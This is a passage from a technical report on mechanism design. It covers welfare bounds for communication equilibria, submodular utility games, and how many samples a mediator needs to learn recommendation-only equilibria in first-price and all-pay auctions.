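This is a double deviation, so in a communication equilibrium it cannot pay. The others' true types have the same distribution as their imaginary ones and are independent of everything else, so the two can trade places in the formula for her expected payoff. This gives

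$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta_i; a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta')}\big[v_i(\theta_i; a_i^*(\theta), a_{-i})\big].$$

The right side now contains her part of the best outcome for the types $\theta$, as smoothness requires. Let $W_\pi$ be the welfare of the equilibrium. Adding up over the players and applying smoothness gives

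$$W_\pi \;\ge\; \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta')}\big[W(\theta; a)\big].$$

The last expectation is the welfare of players with types $\theta$ who follow advice meant for unrelated types $\theta'$. Because values are private, player $i$'s share of it equals what she would earn by reporting a random type and then obeying, while everyone else is honest. That cannot be more than she earns by being honest, so the whole expectation is at most $W_\pi$. Hence $W_\pi \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu W_\pi$, which is the bound. $\blacksquare$

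Under the same assumptions, the bound holds for every communication equilibrium, although Fujii states the theorem only for strategy-representable ones. Fujii writes the equilibrium as a draw of strategies in both steps, so a false report amounts to looking up another entry on the player's own list while the others' lists stay fixed. Fujii describes strategy-representability as necessary for this proof. The derivation above doesn't need it, because it uses $\pi$ directly and the definition of a communication equilibrium already accounts for lies that may change what the mediator tells the others. The bound does not carry over to Bayesian solutions, whose definition doesn't limit what a player could gain by lying.

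The argument also tolerates small errors. If each of $n$ players can gain up to $\varepsilon$ by deviating, both steps lose at most $n\varepsilon$, and the result is

$$W_\pi \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT} - n\varepsilon .$$

### Auctions

In an auction, welfare is the value of the items to the bidders who get them. Payments only move money from bidders to the seller, so they don't affect it. The smoothness condition therefore compares the bidders' payoffs from switching with the seller's revenue $R(a)$ instead of with $W(a)$:

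$$\sum_i v_i(\theta_i; a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda \max_{a'} W(\theta; a') - \mu\, R(a).$$

For a first-price auction of one item, let the bidder with the highest value $v$ switch to a bid of $v/2$, and let everybody else switch to 0. If no rival bids $v/2$ or more, she wins and earns $v/2$. Otherwise revenue $R(a)$ was already at least $v/2$. The payoffs from switching therefore add up to at least $v/2 - R(a)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 1$.

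For auctions of this kind, Fujii extends the bound $\lambda/\max\{1, \mu\}$ to strategy-representable communication equilibria. The result also covers second-price and all-pay auctions, and many combinations of auctions held at once or one after another. The proof here needs only the first of the two steps, because revenue depends only on the bids. In the first-price auction, the winner's value is on average at least half the highest value, even if a mediator helps the bidders collude. The seller may still do badly, since the guarantee does not cover how the bidders and the seller divide that value.

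Actual losses can be much smaller. In the small auction, the mixture of high and low strategies can lose welfare only when a bidder with value 4 plays the high strategy and her rival with value 10 plays the low one. Both then bid 3, and the coin toss that breaks the tie may give the item to the bidder with value 4. Expected welfare is 8.31 dollars out of a possible 8.50, or about 98 percent.

### When each extra choice adds less

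In *The power of mediators*, Fujii studies games with submodular welfare, where a choice adds less the more other choices people have already made. A second volunteer on a task, for instance, adds less than the first. A player's type determines which actions she can take, and one welfare function applies to all combinations of types. The payoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- The players' payoffs add up to no more than the welfare.
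- Each player earns at least her marginal contribution, the amount by which her choice raises the welfare.

Adrian Vetta introduced these games without types in 2002 and called them valid utility games. If each player earns exactly her marginal contribution, the game is a basic utility game.

Both kinds are smooth with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. A player who switches to her part of the best outcome earns at least what that choice adds to welfare, given the others' current choices. By submodularity, the choice would add no more if everybody's current choices and some of the other best choices were already in place. Adding the best choices one at a time therefore shows that the players' payoffs from switching total at least $W(a^*) - W(a)$. Without types, every correlated equilibrium achieves at least half the best welfare.

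With independent types, the guarantees are as follows. The prices of stability are for basic utility games.

| Kind of equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash, strategic form, agent normal form | 1/2 | $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ |
| Communication | 1/2 | between 0.632 and 0.8 |
| Bayesian solution | between 0.316 and 0.441 | 1 |

Fujii uses the same false reports as above to prove that the price of anarchy of 1/2 holds for communication equilibria even without strategy-representability. So the worst-case guarantee is no lower when the mediator asks players for their types than when it hands out strategies. It is unknown whether asking for types improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium, because the true value could still be 0.632.

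The number $1 - 1/e$ is the strategy-representability gap for these games. In a basic utility game, a player's gain from changing her strategy equals the change in total welfare, so the best strategy profile is always a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. To see how good it must be, suppose welfare counts the tasks that get done. Let each player imagine types for the others and do what she would do in the best outcome for those types. If player $i$ does a certain task with probability $q_i$ in the best outcome, she also does it with probability $q_i$ now, but independently of the others. Somebody therefore does it with probability

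$$1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\sum_i q_i} \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac1e\Big)\min\Big\{1, \sum_i q_i\Big\},$$

and the best outcome achieves at most the minimum on the right.

The volunteers choosing between tasks X and Y are playing a basic utility game, and they do better than these guarantees. The coordinator gets 96 percent of the benchmark by handing out strategies and 99 percent by asking for abilities. In the worst Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a flexible volunteer picks X with probability 5/9, so the expected total is 3.8 out of 4.98, or 76 percent.

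### Where asking helps most

The games where a mediator that only hands out strategies does worst can be easy for a mediator that asks players for their private information. Suppose there are 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 tasks, and each volunteer has a private list of about 14 randomly chosen tasks they can do. A mediator that knew all the lists could almost certainly give everyone a different task they can do. Volunteers who know only their own lists will complete at most about 637 tasks on average, because they can't avoid choosing some of the same ones.

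A mediator that asks for the lists can assign nearly all the tasks. An honest volunteer almost always gets a task to herself, which is the most she can earn. She could gain by lying only in the rare cases where no perfect assignment exists, so this is a communication equilibrium up to a very small error.

The difference can be larger when types are correlated. In another of Fujii's examples, each of 100 players sees a list of ten numbers. The lists agree except at one position, where every player has a different number. Each player picks a position and claims the number she has there. Welfare is the number of different position-number pairs claimed. If everyone picked the position where the lists differ, welfare would be 100. But no player can tell from her own list which position that is, and no strategies achieve average welfare above 20.

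A mediator that sees two lists can find the position. If each player earns what her claim adds, all of them earn the maximum of 1, and none has a reason to lie. In games like this with $n$ players, a mediator that only hands out strategies achieves at most $2/\sqrt{n}$ of the benchmark, while one that asks players for their types achieves all of it. Fujii proves that, for submodular welfare, the gap is at most a constant factor worse than this. When types are correlated, the price of anarchy also falls to the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for every kind of equilibrium, so asking helps only if the mediator or the players select a good equilibrium.

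### A harmful mediator that knows too much

Requiring players to report honestly also limits the damage a mediator can do. Suppose $n$ people choose among $n$ market stalls. Half of them have low priority and can each use only one randomly chosen stall. The other half have high priority and can use any stall. Each stall has an income of 1, which goes to the people there with the highest priority and is split equally among them. The best outcome sends the high-priority people to stalls that no low-priority person can use, and for large $n$ about 89 percent of the stalls are then occupied.

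A mediator that knows the types can instead pair each high-priority person with a low-priority person and send both to the same stall. Only about 39 percent of the stalls are then occupied, which is 44 percent of the benchmark. High-priority people still obey because each knows only that the others with high priority are going to random stalls, so every stall looks equally crowded to her. Low-priority people obey because they have no other stall to go to.

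This arrangement is a Bayesian solution, but it fails if the mediator has to ask the players for their private information. A low-priority player could name a stall other than her own. The mediator would then send her rival there, and she might keep her own stall's income.

### Where asking does not help

The upper bound of 0.8 for communication equilibria comes from a game in which the only obstacle is getting one player to be honest. Two bakers deliver bread. Baker 1 has to serve either a large village, worth 2, or a hamlet, worth 0.1. Both are equally likely, and only she knows which one it is. Baker 2 chooses between the north road, which passes both places, and the south road, which leads to another village worth 1. If both bakers serve the same place, its value counts once, and each baker earns what she adds to the total. Each cell lists baker 1's payoff, baker 2's payoff and the total.

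| Baker 1 serves | Baker 2 goes north | Baker 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Large village | 0, 0.1; total 2.1 | 2, 1; total 3 |
| Hamlet | 0, 2; total 2.1 | 0.1, 1; total 1.1 |

The best plan is for baker 2 to go south if baker 1 serves the large village and north if she serves the hamlet. Its expected total is 2.55. A mediator that knows where baker 1 is going can recommend this, and baker 2 will obey.

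But baker 1 always prefers baker 2 to go south. As in the game where the sender always wants h, the mediator's recommendation therefore cannot depend on baker 1's report, and baker 2 learns nothing from it. Baker 2 expects 1.05 from going north and 1 from going south, so she always goes north. The total is 2.1, about 82 percent of the benchmark, and handing out strategies would give the same total. As the hamlet's value shrinks towards zero, the ratio falls towards 4/5.

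This loss depends on requiring an exact equilibrium. Under the best plan, baker 1 can gain only 0.1 by lying, and only when she serves the hamlet, so the plan is a 0.05-approximate communication equilibrium ex ante. As the hamlet's value falls, she gains less by lying, but ruling out the lie completely still reduces the total by almost a fifth. If the hamlet is worth nothing, she no longer cares what baker 2 does when she serves it, and the best plan becomes an exact communication equilibrium.

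## Learning recommendation-only equilibria from samples of bidders' values

The mediators in the previous sections knew the prior. An online advertising platform that bids for many advertisers could also be a mediator, but it probably wouldn't know the distribution of their values. Fu and Lin, who have such platforms in mind, argue that a platform might welcome coordination among bidders because bidding algorithms that learn independently can oscillate and produce low welfare or revenue. Economists usually treat such coordination as collusion against the seller. Fu and Lin prove that a mediator needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples of the values of $n$ bidders to learn the recommendation-only equilibria of many auctions.

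### The auction and the samples

The $n$ bidders compete for a single item. Bidder $i$'s value lies between 0 and $H$ and comes from her own distribution, independently of the other values. Bids also lie between 0 and $H$. The highest bidder gets the item, and a random draw settles ties. If $x_i(b)$ is bidder $i$'s chance of getting the item when the bids are $b$, her payment has the form

$$p_i(b) = x_i(b)\, f_i(b_i) + g_i(b_i).$$

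In a first-price auction $f_i(b_i) = b_i$ and $g_i = 0$, so only the winner pays her bid. In an all-pay auction $f_i = 0$ and $g_i(b_i) = b_i$, so everyone pays their bid, much as contestants spend effort whether or not they win. The result also requires a winner to pay strictly more if she bids more, which excludes second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The result allows a reserve price, because it works like an extra bidder who always bids that price.

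The mediator knows these rules and has $m$ samples, each of which lists one value for every bidder. It wants a distribution $\sigma$ over strategy profiles that gives nobody a reason to disobey. Let $u_i(v_i, b_i, s_{-i})$ be bidder $i$'s expected payoff when her value is $v_i$, she bids $b_i$, and the others use the strategies $s_{-i}$. Fu and Lin use the interim condition, which must hold for every value $v_i$ and every way $\phi$ of choosing a bid from her recommended strategy and her value:

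$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(v_i, s_i(v_i), s_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(v_i, \phi(s_i, v_i), s_{-i})\big] - \varepsilon .$$

Everything here is known except $u_i$, which depends on how the rivals' values are distributed. The mediator therefore has to estimate $u_i$ for every strategy profile it might recommend.

### Equilibrium bids rise with values

Fu and Lin first show which strategies the mediator can ignore. In an exact equilibrium, a bidder never bids less when her value is higher, except at values so low that she has no chance of winning.

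Suppose a bidder receives a strategy that breaks this rule. It tells her to bid $b$ with value $v$ and $b'$ with value $v'$, where $v < v'$ but $b > b'$. Let $X(b)$ be her chance of winning with a bid of $b$, and $P(b)$ her expected payment, given the strategy she has received. Since she is willing to obey with either value,

$$v\,X(b) - P(b) \;\ge\; v\,X(b') - P(b') \qquad\text{and}\qquad v'\,X(b') - P(b') \;\ge\; v'\,X(b) - P(b).$$

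Adding the two inequalities removes the payments and leaves

$$(v' - v)\,\big(X(b') - X(b)\big) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The lower bid $b'$ must therefore win at least as often as $b$. But a higher bid can't win less often, so the two chances are equal. Putting this back into the original inequalities shows that the expected payments are equal too. If she ever won with these bids, she would pay more with the higher one, so she never wins with either. $\blacksquare$

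The proof can use the same functions $X$ and $P$ for both values because neither the rivals' values nor the mediator's draw depends on the bidder's value. When a bidder has no chance of winning, the mediator can put her bids in increasing order without changing anybody's payoff, so it can restrict itself to monotone strategies, in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid.

Approximate equilibria can break the rule. If a bidder might give up as much as $\varepsilon$ by obeying with each value, the same calculation shows only that

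$$X(b) - X(b') \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{v' - v}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a bidder with value 10 can win at most about 3 percentage points less often than she would with value 4. Between values of 4.00 and 4.10, there is no limit on how much less often she can win at the higher value. Approximate equilibria therefore need not be monotone, and Fu and Lin's theorem covers only the monotone ones.

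Fu and Lin (2020) gave another reason to focus on monotone strategies in first-price and all-pay auctions. Whatever her rivals do, a bidder can replace any strategy with a monotone one that earns her at least as much for every value. But changing her bids also changes her rivals' payoffs, so this doesn't show that every approximate equilibrium has a monotone equivalent.

### Gaps between the samples

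Without monotonicity, no finite number of samples is enough. Suppose bidder 1 has value 1 and bids 1/2, while bidder 2's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The mediator has 100 samples of bidder 2's value and wants to compare two strategies for her. In the first, she always bids 0. In the second, she bids 0 if her value is one of the 100 samples and 1 otherwise.

The two strategies are identical on the samples, and bidder 1 appears to win every time and earn 1/2 against either. She does earn 1/2 against the first strategy, but she almost never wins against the second, because a new value will almost certainly fall between the sampled ones. More samples don't help, since they always leave gaps in which a strategy can behave differently.

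The gaps close if each bidder has only finitely many possible values. *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proves that with independent values and at most $k$ possible values per bidder, about $nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate the average of any function with values between 0 and 1. The same samples work for all such functions at once, so they cover every bidding strategy, monotone or not. But the number of samples grows with $k$, which is 1,001 if bidders can value an item at any whole number of cents up to 10 dollars. Fu and Lin remove $k$ from the count by using monotone strategies.

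### Counting patterns

Monotonicity helps because it limits how many different ways a class of functions can behave on a fixed set of samples. A class that can produce every pattern on the samples can fit them by accident, so its behaviour on the samples is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The pseudo-dimension makes this precise. Given $m$ inputs and a threshold for each, a function in the class lies above or below the threshold at each input, which gives a pattern of $m$ labels. The class shatters the inputs if, for some choice of thresholds, its functions produce all $2^m$ patterns. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters.

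A standard theorem connects this number to sampling. If the functions take values between 0 and $H$ and the pseudo-dimension is $d$, then a number of samples proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta + d\,\ln\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

is enough for uniform convergence. This means that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the sample average of every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average. In the auction, each function gives bidder $i$'s payoff for each list of rival values. There is one function for each combination of her value and a monotone strategy profile.

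With two bidders, we can count the patterns by sorting the rival's $m$ sampled values from lowest to highest. For simplicity, we assume that nobody gets the item after a tie. The rival's bids rise with her value, so bidder $i$ wins on the first $k$ samples and loses on the rest, where $k$ can take $m + 1$ values, from 0 to $m$. In a first-price auction, bidder $i$ earns the same amount, her value minus her bid, on every sample where she wins. Comparing this amount with the $k$ thresholds for those samples gives at most $k + 1$ patterns. She earns 0 on the remaining samples, which gives only one pattern there. Altogether there are at most $(m+1)^2$ patterns.

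With five samples, this allows up to 36 patterns, more than the 32 needed for shattering. With six, it allows at most 49, fewer than the 64 needed, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 5, however many values the rival might have. Without monotonicity, the rival could bid high on any subset of the samples and low on the others, so all $2^m$ patterns would be possible for every $m$ and the pseudo-dimension would be infinite.

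For $n$ bidders with random tie-breaking, the argument has three steps.

1. For each rival, sort the samples by her value. Two positions describe her bids: the last sample on which she bids less than bidder $i$, and the first on which she bids more. They tie on any samples in between. The $n - 1$ rivals together have at most $(m+1)^{2(n-1)}$ combinations of positions.
2. These positions determine, for every sample, whether bidder $i$ loses, wins alone, or ties with a certain number of rivals. That makes at most $n + 1$ different results. Her payoff is the same on all samples with the same result, so each result contributes at most $m + 1$ patterns, and all of them together contribute at most $(m+1)^{n+1}$.
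3. Multiplying the two numbers gives fewer than $(m+1)^{3n}$ patterns. Shattering requires $2^m$ of them, so $m$ can be at most of the order of $n \log n$.

Solving the inequality shows that the pseudo-dimension is at most 227 for ten bidders and at most 534, slightly more than double, for twenty.

### How many samples the mediator needs

Combining this count with the uniform convergence theorem gives the upper bound. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

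$$m = O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\,n \log n \,\log\frac{H}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\right]\right)$$

samples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the mediator can then estimate every bidder's interim payoff to within $\varepsilon$, for every value she might have and every monotone strategy profile. It simply averages her payoff over the sampled values of her rivals.

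The table starts with ten bidders, values up to 10 dollars, an error of 10 cents and a failure probability of 1/100, and shows how the formula's value grows when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Samples multiply by | Without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many bidders | 2.5 | 2 |
| Half the error | 4.6 | 4 |
| A tenth of the failure probability | 1.02 | 1 |

The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, the mediator would need about 1.1 million samples for an error of 10 cents, or 6,000 for an error of one dollar. Fu and Lin call the requirement moderate, which is a fair description of how it grows, but a platform would need a large data set to reduce the error to one percent of the highest value.

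The factor $n$ arises because the same samples must work for all strategy profiles at once. If the mediator fixed a single profile in advance, it would only need to estimate the distribution of the highest rival bid for each bidder, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples would be enough. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) study a task of this kind, estimating how much a bidder could gain by misreporting her value when everybody else bids truthfully. In a first-price auction, only the highest rival value then matters, and the pseudo-dimension is exactly 2 for any number of bidders.

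### Why fewer samples are not enough

Fu and Lin also prove a lower bound for first-price auctions. For $\varepsilon < 1/4000$ and $\delta < 1/20$, there are value distributions for which no algorithm can estimate the payoffs under all monotone strategies from

$$m \;\le\; \frac{1}{4 \times 10^8} \cdot \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. In these auctions every value is 0 or 1. The last bidder always has value 1 and bids 1/2. Each of the others has value 1 only rarely, with a probability of either $(1 + 2000\varepsilon)/n$ or $(1 - 2000\varepsilon)/n$. The algorithm does not know which bidders have the slightly higher probability.

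Suppose some of these bidders bid just above 1/2 when their value is 1, and the rest always bid 0. The last bidder wins only if nobody in the first group has value 1, so her payoff depends on who is in that group. An algorithm that could estimate her payoff for every possible group could search for the group of a given size that gives her the highest payoff. That group would consist mostly of bidders with the lower probability of having value 1, so finding it would reveal nearly every bidder's probability.

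But the samples contain too little information for that. In $m$ samples, a particular bidder has value 1 about $m/n$ times, give or take $\sqrt{m/n}$. The expected count differs by $4000\varepsilon m/n$ between the two possible probabilities. This difference is detectable above the random variation only when $m$ is at least on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$.

The upper and lower bounds on the number of samples grow at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but they leave the actual number very uncertain. With 1,000 bidders and an error of 1/5000, the lower bound shows only that 62 samples are too few, while the upper bound's formula with a constant of 1 gives more than a trillion. The lower bound also applies only to estimating all the payoffs, so finding a single equilibrium might take fewer samples.

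### Shuffling the columns

Even with accurate payoffs, the mediator still needs an auction it can solve. Treating the list of samples as the prior, with each sample equally likely, makes the bidders' values correlated, even though the true values are independent. With the two samples (4, 10) and (10, 4), for example, a bidder with value 10 would know that her rival's value is 4, which she could not know in the real auction.

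The mediator can instead draw each bidder's value separately from that bidder's own column of samples. In the example, the pairs (4, 4), (4, 10), (10, 4) and (10, 10) then each have probability 1/4. Fu and Lin call this the empirical product distribution and show that payoffs calculated from it are also accurate.

To prove this, write the samples as a table with one row per sample and one column per bidder, and shuffle each column independently. Since the true values are independent, the rows of the shuffled table are again $m$ independent draws from the true distribution. The uniform convergence theorem therefore applies to the shuffled table too. Averaging over all possible shuffles pairs every value in one column equally often with every value in the others. For any payoff function $h$, the average over shuffles is therefore exactly the average under the product distribution $E$:

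$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffles}}\Big[\frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m h(\text{row } j)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim E}\big[h(v)\big].$$

Suppose this average is wrong by $2\varepsilon$ or more for some $h$ with values between 0 and $H$. Then at least a fraction $\varepsilon/H$ of the shuffles must be wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more, because no shuffle can be wrong by more than $H$. But a random table with a random shuffle is this inaccurate for some function with probability at most $\delta$. Tables for which so many shuffles fail therefore have probability at most $\delta H/\varepsilon$. The error doubles and the failure probability grows by a factor of $H/\varepsilon$. The mediator can make up for both with more samples, and the formula for the upper bound stays the same apart from its constant. $\blacksquare$

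How much this step matters depends on the functions being averaged. For payoffs under monotone strategies, the original list of samples is accurate enough, and the mediator shuffles only to make the values independent. For arbitrary functions, shuffling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (Lin, 2022) shows that the original list can need about $k^n/\varepsilon^2$ samples even when the true values are independent, because with fewer samples most combinations of values will not have appeared. For ten bidders with ten possible values each, $k^n$ is ten billion, while the corresponding factor for separate columns, $nk$, is 100.

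### From payoffs to equilibria

The last step compares the true auction with the sample auction, in which values are drawn from $E$. A bidder's gain from disobeying is the difference between two payoffs, so if each payoff estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the estimated gain is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true gain. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every monotone $\varepsilon'$-approximate equilibrium of the sample auction is an $(\varepsilon' + 2\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium of the true auction. The mediator can therefore recommend a monotone equilibrium that it finds in the sample auction, with at most $2\varepsilon$ of extra error. The same bound holds in the other direction, so every monotone equilibrium of the true auction is a $2\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the sample auction.

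The small auction with bids of 0, 3 and 6 shows how an equilibrium can change slightly between the sampled and true distributions. Suppose the value 10 now has a true probability of 0.70, but appears in only 65 percent of each bidder's samples. The mediator tells both bidders to follow the low strategy, which is to bid 0 with value 4 and bid 3 with value 10. The table shows the expected payoffs of a bidder with value 4.

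| | Sample auction | True auction |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys and bids 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Disobeys and bids 3 | 0.675 | 0.650 |

A bidder with value 10 prefers to obey in both auctions. The low strategy is therefore an exact equilibrium in the sample auction, but in the true auction a bidder with value 4 can gain 5 cents by disobeying. The two estimates are too high by 10 and 2.5 cents, so the errors partly cancel and her gain from disobeying changes by only 7.5 cents.

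The proof requires only the rivals' strategies to be monotone, and they are if the rivals obey their recommendations. The bidder's deviation need not be monotone, because an interim payoff fixes the bidder's own value and bid, and the estimates cover every pair of value and bid.

Correlating the recommendations also requires no extra samples. The estimates are accurate for every monotone profile at once, so they are equally accurate for any random mixture of profiles. The mediator can therefore learn recommendation-only equilibria from the same number of samples that Fu and Lin found in 2020 to be sufficient for Bayes-Nash equilibria.

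### Other ways of using samples in auctions

Most earlier work on learning from sampled values is about how a seller can choose an auction that maximizes revenue. According to *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), Richard Cole and Tim Roughgarden began the formal study of this problem in 2014. This work usually assumes a truthful auction, in which every bidder does best by bidding her value. The seller then doesn't need to predict bidders' strategies, but still has to choose among a huge number of possible auctions.

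Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, showed that for values between 0 and 1, $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best revenue. Earlier upper bounds were of order $n/\varepsilon^3$. Guo, Huang and Zhang's lower bound uses much the same kind of auction as Fu and Lin's, in which one bidder's value is certain and many others only rarely have a value that matters.

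The next table compares these tasks for values between 0 and 1, leaving out logarithms.

| What the samples are for | Samples |
|---|---|
| Payoffs under one strategy profile fixed in advance | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Payoffs under all monotone profiles, and so all monotone approximate equilibria | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The truthful auction with the highest revenue | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Averages of all bounded functions, with $k$ possible values per bidder | $nk/\varepsilon^2$ |

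In 2020, Fu and Lin applied their method to auctions in which bidders must pay to learn their own values, as house buyers do when they order an inspection. For a descending-price auction, where the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it, about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to find an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The welfare at this equilibrium, after subtracting inspection costs, is at least $1 - 1/e$ of the highest possible welfare, minus $\varepsilon$.

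### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem bounds the number of samples, but not the time needed to compute a correlated equilibrium from them. For a bidder with twenty possible values and ten bids, monotonicity reduces the number of strategies from $10^{20}$ to about ten million, but a mediator for two bidders would still have about $10^{14}$ pairs to consider. Peng and Rubinstein's learning dynamics avoid listing the strategies, but they choose a bid for each value separately, so the strategies they recommend need not be monotone. For non-monotone strategies, the mediator would have to use the bound of $nk/\varepsilon^2$.

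Fu and Lin show that if a polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding Bayes-Nash equilibria of first-price auctions when bidders' values are independent and have finitely many possibilities, then one also exists for arbitrary independent distributions, including continuous ones. The second algorithm runs the first on the sample auction, so its running time does not depend on how many values a bidder could have under the true distributions.

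The mediator also needs samples of values, but most platforms mainly observe bids. In the small auction, a bid of 3 might come from a bidder with value 4 who follows the high strategy or from one with value 10 who follows the low strategy. Inferring values from bids usually requires assuming that the bids are in equilibrium, which is hard to justify if bidders know that their bids will affect later auctions.

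Hartline and Taggart (2016), in *Non-revelation Mechanism Design*, also assume that bidders play an equilibrium, but use the bids to redesign the auction. They consider a market that repeats many times, with one new bidder from each of $n$ populations in every round. Their mechanism uses only the rank of a bidder's bid among other bids from her own population. Everyone in a population faces the same situation, so in equilibrium a higher rank means a higher value. When the mechanism links $T$ rounds this way, it loses at most a fraction of the order of $\sqrt[3]{n/T}$ of the best possible welfare or revenue. With ten populations and 10,000 rounds, that is about a tenth, ignoring constants. This approach replaces the auction's rules, whereas Fu and Lin's mediator advises the bidders without changing the rules.

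The exchange argument relies on bids rising with values, which has no obvious meaning when several items are for sale. For example, a bidder who values two items at 4 and 10 dollars has neither a higher nor a lower type than one who values them at 10 and 4. Fu and Lin ask whether some other property of equilibrium strategies could replace monotonicity, for instance in simultaneous first-price auctions. They also leave open what happens when values are correlated, and whether a mediator can efficiently learn communication equilibria, which need not be monotone even for a single item.

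## Whether communication equilibria can be learned from samples

Fu and Lin leave open whether communication equilibria can be learned, because their theorem depends on two properties of recommendation-only equilibria: recommended bids rise with values, and a bidder learns nothing about her rivals' values from her recommendation. A mediator that asks bidders for their values can produce equilibria with neither property.

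Suppose two bidders may again bid 0, 3 or 6 dollars, but each now values the item at 7 or 8 dollars, independently and with equal probability. The mediator asks both for their values, then tells both to bid 3 if the reports match and 6 if they differ.

| Recommended bid | Value 7: obeys | Value 7: best other bid | Value 8: obeys | Value 8: best other bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
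| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Obeying the recommendation is always best, and lying about one's value doesn't help, because every report leads to a recommendation of 3 half the time. So this matching rule is an exact communication equilibrium. But against a rival with value 8, a bidder bids 6 if her own value is 7 and only 3 if it is 8. Her recommendation also reveals her rival's value.

Incentives still prevent a bidder's chance of winning, averaged over her rivals' values, from falling as her value rises, for the same reason that bids must rise in a recommendation-only equilibrium. In this example, the chance is one half for both values. But the average depends on the distribution, which the mediator doesn't know, so this constraint doesn't limit how a rule can behave on a particular set of samples.

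Nobody appears to have answered Fu and Lin's question as of early December 2026. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees, but for Bayes-Nash equilibria rather than communication equilibria. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies communication equilibria with a known prior. In Yorulmaz and Başar's work, the mediator has to learn the players' payoffs.

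The answer depends on whether the mediator wants any communication equilibrium, a nearly best one, or the whole set. Known theorems settle a good part of each case. This report connects those theorems to communication equilibria through its own derivations, which have not been published.

### Finding some communication equilibrium

In the auctions that Fu and Lin study, the mediator can already find a communication equilibrium from about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples when values lie between 0 and 1. It learns a monotone recommendation-only equilibrium from the samples. This remains an equilibrium if the mediator asks each bidder for her value and sends her only the bid that her strategy assigns to that value.

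An equilibrium of the sample auction specifies bids only for sampled values, but a real bidder's value may lie between them. If there are finitely many possible bids, the mediator can choose a bid for each missing value that is a best reply to what the rivals are likely to have been told, given the rest of the bidder's list. These added bids don't affect the rivals in the sample auction, because the missing values never occur there. They also rise with values, by the same argument as in an exact equilibrium, except where the bidder never wins.

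If all bidders draw their values from the same continuous distribution, the mediator can also do this quickly. An algorithm by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with monotone bids using only the probability that a value is below $x$, for about $1/\varepsilon$ choices of $x$. The mediator can estimate these probabilities from its pooled samples, interpolating between neighbouring values. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true probability, a bidder's estimated chance of beating $n-1$ rivals is off by at most $(n-1)\eta$. Keeping the payoff error near $\varepsilon$ takes about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ values, which is again about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples because each sample contains $n$ values.

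Simulated play also works outside auctions. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) notes that recent methods, including Peng and Rubinstein's, can approximate correlated equilibria of general Bayesian games using only samples from the prior, if the number of types is known. Fujii's algorithm for communication equilibria needs only payoffs and samples of the other players' types given a player's own type.

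When types are independent, those draws don't depend on the player's own type. One fresh sample per round therefore gives every simulated player an unbiased estimate of her payoff for each of her types and actions. The random errors in these estimates add about as much to her average regret as the algorithm does. For an ex ante error of 0.05 with ten types and five actions, the number of samples is therefore of the same order as the 3,200 rounds in Fujii's bound. It grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

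These methods make little use of the mediator's ability to ask, because everything they find is strategy-representable.

### Finding a nearly best one

Asking players for their types sometimes makes learning unnecessary. The communication equilibrium for the matching game always wins, whatever the prior is. More generally, if all players have identical payoffs, a mediator that knows those payoffs can recommend the best actions for every combination of reports, and nobody has a reason to lie, so the mediator needs no samples. A mediator that hands out whole strategies does need samples in the matching game, because it must choose which of the four combinations of types to lose.

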